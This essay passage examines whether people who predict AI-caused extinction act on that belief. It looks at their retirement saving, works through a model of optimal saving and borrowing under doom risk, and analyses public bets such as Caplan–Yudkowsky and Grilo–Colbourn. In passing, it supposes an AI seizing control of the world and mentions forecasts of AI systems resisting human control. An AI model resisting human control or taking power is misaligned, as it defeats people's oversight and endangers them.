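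| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Has stopped contributing |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction in the coming decades, 5% in the next few years | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | Extinction possible, a disaster on the scale of Covid quite likely within five years without precautions | No change |

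Six people can't represent a whole field, and the most alarmed of them doesn't save the least. Gleave saves more because he fears that AI will take his job. He has put about half of his money into global share indexes and some into companies that supply chips and computing power for AI. If AI matters less than he expects, he will lose money on those companies but have many years of wages to make up for it.

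Soares told The Atlantic, "I do not save for retirement right now." He still has a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, from his time at Google. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that he hasn't paid into it for ten years.

Krueger has also decided not to have children, which is a much bigger commitment than a $100 bet. But a person who thinks doom is fairly unlikely can still choose not to have children out of fear for them.

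A few anecdotes suggest that Soares isn't alone. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, the forum user tobyj recalls an AI alignment researcher saying at a London party in 2022 that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, because they all doubted they would need it. This is a second-hand story about one workplace, and tobyj admits to a so-so memory. Several people replied that they were still paying into their pensions.

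Another commenter regretted every dollar they had put into their pension after seeing Google's Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI's video generator Sora. Their best guess for when powerful AI would arrive had hardly moved, but they no longer thought it could take very long. It makes sense to focus on the chance of a very late arrival more than the most likely date, because a 30-year-old's pension is useful only if life is still fairly normal when they retire.

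People may also stop saving without expecting doom. Musk thinks abundance will make retirement savings unnecessary. The pension researcher Olivia Mitchell has objected that AI's wealth may not reach everyone, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. The economist Anton Korinek and his wife, Sharon, were preparing for AI to upend the economy rather than to kill them. She said in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that they were taking an extra, very expensive vacation that year.

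Some people who fear AI have given up money. Krueger says he has turned down huge financial incentives to work for technology companies. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, he gave up his shares shortly before the company was due to go public, according to Fortune (2026). A pessimist who wanted to spend as much as possible before the end would have kept the shares to sell. Coxon's decision shows that he was willing to give up money for his principles, but not how likely he thinks doom is.

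### What a sensible plan would look like

To judge whether these people are acting on their beliefs, we need to know what those beliefs should lead them to do. Suppose Maya will earn $60,000 a year after tax for 35 years and then receive a public pension of $30,000 a year for 15 years. Her savings earn nothing after inflation, and she has logarithmic utility. If she ignores the risk of doom, her best plan is to spend $51,000 every year, which means saving $9,000 a year while she works.

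Now suppose that doom may come within the next ten years, but not after that. The table shows how much she should save during those years if she can't borrow, and what the change in her saving is worth to her, measured as an increase in her spending in every year she is alive. The last column gives the highest interest rate, after inflation, at which she should take out even a small loan due in ten years.

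| Chance of doom within ten years | Best yearly saving until then | What the change is worth | Highest interest rate worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $4,600 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 50% | Nothing | 2.4% | 5% |
| 95% | Nothing | 14% | 32% |

At 10%, Maya should halve her saving, but the gain is so small that she might reasonably not bother. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given about this estimate for the next decade, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Many worried people are probably in a similar position. When tobyj asked guests at a 2023 event on AI governance to mark their views on a chart, the largest group put the chance of catastrophe at about 25% in around 20 years. If the danger is constant over that period, the chance is about 13% in ten years.

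If the chance of doom within ten years is above about 19%, Maya should stop saving for now. If she does and the world survives, she will live on $48,750 a year instead of $51,000. The loss would be larger if her savings could have earned a good return. If her employer added a dollar for every dollar she saved, she should keep contributing until the chance of doom reached about 59%. So the alignment researcher's colleagues may have been right to take only the minimum pension, since British employers normally contribute to it.

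By this standard, Soares and Krueger are acting roughly as people with their beliefs should. Mowshowitz saves more than is optimal under the model, but he says that planning for retirement gives him and his family security, and the model doesn't account for peace of mind.

Yampolskiy argues that even a 0.1% chance of survival is worth saving for, because he wouldn't want to be poor if he survived. With logarithmic utility, a chance that small would justify saving almost nothing. But his 99.9% estimate of doom covers a whole century. If the danger is the same every year, he has about a 50% chance of surviving the next ten years and a 25% chance of surviving the next twenty, which is a much better reason to keep some money for old age.

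Suppose a bank lends Maya money at 3% a year after inflation until the ten years are up, then lets her repay it over the next 40 years with no further interest. At a 50% chance of doom, her best loan is about $84,000, but it benefits her only as much as a 0.4% increase in her spending would. At a 95% chance, her best loan is about $530,000 even at 10% interest, and it benefits her as much as a 38% increase in spending would.

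Caplan is right that someone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years should want to borrow massively. But a person who earns $60,000 a year is unlikely to find a bank that will lend them almost nine years' pay and wait ten years for the first repayment. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 50% has good reason to stop paying into a pension but very little to gain from a large loan. In his remark, Caplan doesn't distinguish between this person and the one who is nearly certain.

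Caplan also asks only about people who borrow to enjoy themselves. Colbourn had been willing to take far more than Caplan's $250 from optimists, but he wanted to use the money to help prevent doom, so he wasn't the kind of borrower Caplan was looking for.

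## What these bets are meant to achieve

Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in 2017 and Colbourn $250 in 2026. Neither sum would buy much enjoyment before the world ended or do much for a political campaign, so people who bet such sums presumably want something besides the money. They may want to show that they are sincere, measure how strongly somebody believes in doom, put a prediction on the public record, or persuade others. A bet can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

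### Caplan's case for betting

Caplan thinks public debate is full of people who exaggerate, speak vaguely, and treat whatever happens as proof they were right. In *The Silence of the Bets*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he argues that if everyone expected people to bet on their claims, such people would go quiet and more careful thinkers could hear each other. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls a bet a "tax on bullshit". In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), he adds that agreeing on a bet's terms forces people to be precise, and that even small bets change what people say.

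The 2017 bet made both sides more precise. Caplan and Yudkowsky had to decide, for example, who would win if someone who controlled an AI deliberately used it to end the world.

In Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan also calls betting "the gold standard of belief revelation" and says a normal person who refuses to bet is being "shifty as a weasel". By this reasoning, people who predict AI doom but won't bet on it don't really believe it.

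Cowen now suspects the same of pessimists who won't buy put options, but he used to worry about such demands. In *Must you bet your views?* (Marginal Revolution, 2009), he feared that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas". He thought people's investments were their real bets, but that people should be free to keep them private. Cowen can't distinguish a pessimist who buys puts and tells nobody from one who has done nothing.

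Caplan wrote in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that betting taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. But a pessimist can consider the criticism, keep their opinion, and have good reasons to turn down the bet they are offered.

### Why a sincere pessimist might refuse

Someone who puts the chance of doom in the next ten years at 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate, can't reasonably promise to repay much more than they would on an ordinary loan. Few people would lend to a stranger on those terms, so this pessimist will mostly receive offers that they are right to refuse.

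The deadline can also be too early. Someone who thinks doom is 80% likely by 2045 may think it only 15% likely by 2030. They should refuse Caplan's terms, although they are far more frightened than most people. If they accepted and doom came in 2032, they would have lost the bet despite correctly expecting doom by 2045.

Betting can also lose the pessimist respect. Someone who wants a government to regulate AI has to seem sensible to officials, and a public bet on human extinction may not help. The same sceptic may decide that a campaigner who still pays into a pension is faking their fear and that one who has spent their pension on a last trip round the world is a crank.

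Some reasons for declining a bet have nothing to do with AI. One writer at Econlib had no ethical objection to betting, but had become more risk-averse with age and wouldn't make a large bet without consulting their wife, who would hate to see them lose thousands of dollars. Well-known people also get too many challenges to accept them all. In *Some points on betting*, the economist Eli Dourado says he often receives belligerent or odd challenges, and imagines that Cowen, with over twenty times as many Twitter followers, finds them exhausting.

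In a rebuttal on X, someone asked whether people who feared nuclear war were hypocrites if they didn't make extreme financial decisions. Most of them probably weren't. Someone who put the risk at 1% a year would expect about a 10% chance of nuclear war over a decade, and at that level even the best change to their saving would bring them almost no benefit.

The comparison is less help to people who say doom is nearly certain and very close. The psychologist Paul Bloom met a computer science professor who put the chance of human extinction in about ten years at 99%. Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the question. Bloom suspected that the man's views had no effect on how he lived. If so, it would be fair to doubt that he believed the 99% figure, since anyone who did could gain a lot by spending their savings. But he might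 still have sincerely thought doom was 20% or 30% likely, which is frightening enough to justify giving talks about it.

Refusing a bet is therefore evidence of disbelief only if the terms would have been good for someone who held the belief and had no other reason to refuse.

### What accepting shows

Accepting a bet can show that someone is sincere if the bet would cost too much for a person who was only pretending. A reader named Silas Barta, commenting on Caplan's 2017 announcement, mocked the idea that you could prove your sincerity about the most important matters by betting a trivial part of your income.

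He was right about that bet. If the market returns 2% a year, someone who took Yudkowsky's side while secretly sure humanity would survive would lose about $71 by 2030, compared with taking an ordinary loan. Many public figures would pay that for the attention. On Grilo's terms, someone pretending in the same way would lose about €8,000, so Colbourn's acceptance is much more convincing evidence of sincere belief.

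Reputation may matter more than the stake. In the comments at Econlib (2016), Greg G argued that the main penalty for a bad bet is public humiliation, because people quickly forget most failed predictions. John S disagreed and pointed to Caplan's "Bettor's Oath", in which he promises not to shame anyone who loses to him. That promise doesn't stop other people from shaming the loser.

A person can also accept for reasons that have nothing to do with doom or publicity, so accepting doesn't show that someone believes in doom. Suppose Leo owes €10,000 on credit cards at 25% a year after inflation. If he paid nothing for 3.67 years, the debt would grow to about €22,700. If he accepted Grilo's terms and paid off the cards, he would owe only €20,000, so he should accept even if he is certain the world will survive. An impatient person who would rather have one holiday now than two in 2028 might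 accept too.

It would help to know which other loans the bettors would take. If Leo would pay 25% a year for a loan due next month, he is probably short of cash. If someone refuses that loan but accepts a similar rate on a debt due in 2028, they are more likely to be thinking about doom.

Grilo sent the money straight to PauseAI, so Colbourn's motive for accepting the offer wasn't to pay his own bills. His acceptance is good evidence that he cares about stopping AI development, but weaker evidence of the exact probability he gives to doom.

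### Measuring a belief

When a pessimist accepts a prepaid bet, the break-even formula, d > 1 − R/k, gives a lower bound on their doom probability. For Colbourn's bet with Grilo the bound is 40%, so Colbourn's probability could be 41% or 99%. If Colbourn had also refused to repay three times the money, and only because of the price, his probability would have to lie between 40% and 60%. Measuring a belief more precisely would require offering a list of multiples, as the researchers offered Camping's followers a list of later payments.

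Even the lower bound depends on assuming that the pessimist intends to repay, has no cheaper source of money, gets the full benefit of the payment before doom, and values a dollar in 2028 as much as a dollar now. They must also want only money from the bet.

Publicity makes the last assumption doubtful. Let V be what the publicity is worth to the pessimist for each unit of money received, measured in money on the repayment date. The bound becomes

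d > 1 − (R + V)/k.

If the attention was worth €4,000 to Colbourn, his acceptance shows only that he put doom above 20%, and if it was worth €8,000, it shows nothing about his probability. Publicity can distort a smaller bet even more easily. With the market at 2%, publicity worth $71 would have been enough to make Yudkowsky's side attractive to someone with no belief in doom.

The economist Noah Smith, quoted in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, raised the broader problem that a bet's risk depends on what else the bettor owns, so a bet may be a way of offsetting some other risk. According to Marginal Revolution, two people who each thought Smith was an idiot once made bets with him, but he had arranged the bets so that he couldn't lose.

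Someone could do this with bets on doom. Suppose Priya takes $100 from an optimist, promising to repay $150 in 2030, and gives it to a pessimist who promises to pay her $200 then. If the world survives and the pessimist pays, she makes $50. If doom comes, she loses nothing. The optimist may think she expects the end of the world, and the pessimist may think she dismisses it, but neither bet depends on her opinion.

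Tabarrok thinks such cases are unusual because most bets have no close substitute in other markets. That defence is weaker for prepaid bets on extinction, which work much like loans.

Caplan instead replies that people keep their decisions in separate mental compartments, so they hardly consider their investments when someone asks them to bet on a particular question. This may be true of a casual $100 bet, but it doesn't describe Colbourn, who discussed his start-up shares, cryptocurrency and borrowing costs when he explained why he had accepted.

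The bet is even weaker evidence of what the optimist believes, because doom would wipe out their other investments along with the debt. *Should you announce your bets publicly?* gives the example of a seven-year loan at 15% a year that the two sides presented as a bet on AI. The lender could have borrowed the money commercially at a much lower rate and lent it on, so the loan isn't evidence of what they expected from AI.

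### A record the pessimist can't win

In Econlib's *What a Bet Shows* (2017), Caplan argues that a long betting record shows much more than a single bet. He compares a bet to a tennis match, which a weaker player might win by luck, and a long record to a tennis ranking. He had won all 14 of his bets by then, and took this as almost certain proof of his superior knowledge and judgement.

Some of his readers weren't convinced. Andrew_FL objected that the bets covered many subjects, and that 14 wins on one subject would have been far more impressive than one win on each of 14. MikeP observed that Caplan often bets on things staying as they are. Someone who picks only bets they are 95% likely to win has about an even chance of winning 14 in a row. Another reader, Nick, thought a better measure was a bettor's long-run earnings, which take the odds into account.

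Even a long record of bets on extinction is useless, because if anyone is alive to read it, the optimist has won every bet. After a hundred such bets, a surviving optimist would have a perfect record whether the danger had been 1% or 60%.

One commenter on the 2017 bet imagined many possible worlds and argued that if 55% of them end by 2030, Caplan gains prestige in the other 45%, while Yudkowsky gains it in none. Paying the pessimist first lets them use the money before the predicted end, but people don't give someone credit for a prediction before it comes true.

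The pessimist can be almost right and still lose the bet. If an AI has seized control of the world by 1 January 2030 but hasn't yet killed everyone, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200.

Survival is some evidence against the pessimist, but how much depends on the probability they gave. Anyone who remembers only that the pessimist lost the bet will miss this. Suppose an onlooker starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 50% or almost zero. If the world survives, they should think almost zero is twice as likely as 50%. If the two options were instead 10% and almost zero, they should still give the 10% estimate a 47% chance of being right.

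### Forecasting the steps before doom

A pessimist can build a better record by predicting steps on the way to doom. Suppose a pessimist gives one step an 80% chance and an optimist gives it 20%. If it happens, it favours the pessimist's view by four to one. If two more steps follow, and the pessimist and optimist disagreed as much about each of those, the three steps together favour the pessimist's view by 64 to one.

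Longterm Wiki credits Yudkowsky with a success of this kind. In 2021 he gave AI more than a 16% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and it did. The wiki marks this forecast as correct, which is generous, because someone who says 16% still thinks the event probably won't happen. The result counts in his favour only against people who thought it less likely, for example by two to one over someone who said 8%.

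It also gives no evidence about whether such an AI would kill anyone. An optimist could lose every bet about what AI can do and still think it harmless. Karnofsky's bet with Caplan has the same limitation. Caplan expects AI to take decades to change the economy, as electricity and the internet did, so a sudden boom would prove him wrong about its power without showing that it was dangerous.

Forecasts of dangerous behaviour, such as AI systems resisting human control or causing deaths, are more relevant. They suit pessimists who expect visible trouble before extinction. Yudkowsky is more confident about the outcome of AI development than about the path to it, so his view is hard to score this way. In his debates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects smoother progress, Yudkowsky proposed that Christiano list specific predictions so that Yudkowsky could look for ones to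 bet against. A critic complained that a view like Yudkowsky's yields either no distinctive short-term predictions or ones that are hard to bet on.

This leaves other people with little to check before extinction, though it isn't a sign that he is insincere or wrong. A pessimist who expects no warning also can't expect to gain much credibility from step-by-step forecasts.

### Why Yudkowsky made the 2017 bet

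Yudkowsky explained his motive in a comment on Caplan's announcement. In 2016 he had bet several thousand dollars that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and several thousand more that Donald Trump would not become president. He lost both bets, although a group of highly rated forecasters had been on the same side. Caplan had won all of his own bets. Yudkowsky therefore asked to bet that AI would destroy the world, hoping to take advantage of his own record of losing and Caplan's record of winning.

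The joke became part of the terms, which required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed. One reader, Kevin Dick, guessed that Yudkowsky saw a tiny chance that Caplan's winning streak influenced events, and was buying very cheap insurance. Scott Sumner thought Yudkowsky might just have hoped that publicity would lead to better policy.

Yudkowsky cautioned that the origin of the bet didn't necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance", meaning a firm judgement of the probability. But he thought people might learn something from the joke. When he imagined what to ask of Caplan's powers, his gut feeling was that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably request.

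The best-known bet on doom is a poor measure of the pessimist's belief. Yudkowsky's explanation gives no reason to think he worked out how likely doom had to be for the bet to be profitable. A reader called blink had already pointed out that it was hard to infer his beliefs from a bet he obviously wanted to lose.

Yudkowsky did take Caplan's record seriously. Five months later, in a comment under Econlib's post on what bets show, he wrote that Caplan won a lot of bets and that this "means something important". If it means that Caplan has good judgement, then the record is also a reason to give some weight to Caplan's view of AI, and Yudkowsky can't treat it only as a source of good luck. It is still much weaker evidence on AI than it would be if Caplan's bets had been about technology.

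### Betting for publicity

Colbourn was more direct about wanting attention. In the comments under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo told the users OscarD and calebp that they were right to see signalling as a major motive, and Colbourn confirmed it. He wanted to back his view with money, and wanted people who dismissed the danger to do the same. He would consider it a success if interest in the bet led even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did.

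Another commenter suggested that a smaller bet might have been enough. Colbourn answered that Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made one. He thought a new bet needed a significant sum to have the same impact.

Colbourn had also hoped for a different opponent. He wanted to bet with "enemies, not friends", in particular an effective accelerationist (e/acc), someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Grilo came from effective altruism, a movement in which many people already worry about AI. Colbourn thought a bet was a weaker signal if his opponent agreed that AI was a problem and disagreed only about its size.

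An e/acc would probably have brought the bet to an audience that needed more persuading. One commenter thought the bet might also help by giving anyone waiting for Colbourn's repayment a financial reason to want AI slowed down. The commenter expected this effect to be small, and it should be close to zero for a committed e/acc, who sees no danger in AI and so won't think that slowing it down makes repayment more likely.

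It is hard to tell whether the bet with Grilo persuaded anyone. One reader took the long discussion under the post as evidence that it had worked. But most of that discussion was about loans, collateral and the odds, and several readers asked to bet against Colbourn themselves, so the bet seems to have drawn attention to its terms as well as to his warning.

The publicity could also hurt Colbourn's cause later, even if he is right about the danger and wrong only about the date. He gets attention while the danger still lies ahead, but if the world survives until January 2028, he will have to pay in public, and opponents of a pause can cite his mistake indefinitely.

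### Does publicity corrupt the evidence?

One commenter on Grilo's post, whose identity is uncertain, thought it slightly bad to make a losing bet in public, present it as a judgement about the facts, and hope to make up the loss in publicity for a cause. If many people did this, the odds in public bets would no longer reflect what anyone believed. The commenter still praised Colbourn for being unusually open about it.

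The commenter's more extreme example was the investor Balaji Srinivasan's losing bet that Bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. *Should you announce your bets publicly?* describes such a bet as agreeing, when one Bitcoin cost about $30,000, to buy one for $1 million in 90 days. Anyone who expected the price to pass $1 million could have bought one at the market price and made far more. The essay concludes that people who bet this way are paying for a signal, and that the loss becomes a "business expense".

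Colbourn replied that his own bet wasn't a losing one. He thought there was a 50% chance of doom, in which case he wouldn't have to pay, and he expected his investments to more than double in the meantime.

The first part of his reply is correct if he believes the 50% figure, since his expected repayment then equals the donation. But the reply can't reassure someone who doubts that he believes it. A person who secretly put the chance of doom at 5% would expect to lose €9,000 and could give the same explanation. The high returns don't show that he believes it either, because someone could expect them without believing in doom.

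The objection is therefore right about measurement. Colbourn's openness reduces the harm because readers know to allow for the publicity, but they still don't know how much the publicity was worth to him.

*Should you announce your bets publicly?* recommends making more bets anonymously, perhaps with a trusted third party to judge them. Anonymity would remove the reward for showing off and stop rich people from gaining authority simply by staking more than others can afford. A third party could also collect the multiples that many anonymous pessimists would accept and publish only the totals. We would learn more about their beliefs from those totals than we do from a few famous bets.

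One reader of the essay saw nothing wrong with public figures betting for attention, as long as everyone understands that their motives are mixed. The reader added that even a bet with a distant deadline has the immediate benefit of prompting discussion. That benefit was a large part of why Colbourn wanted to bet, and he would have had to give it up to bet anonymously.
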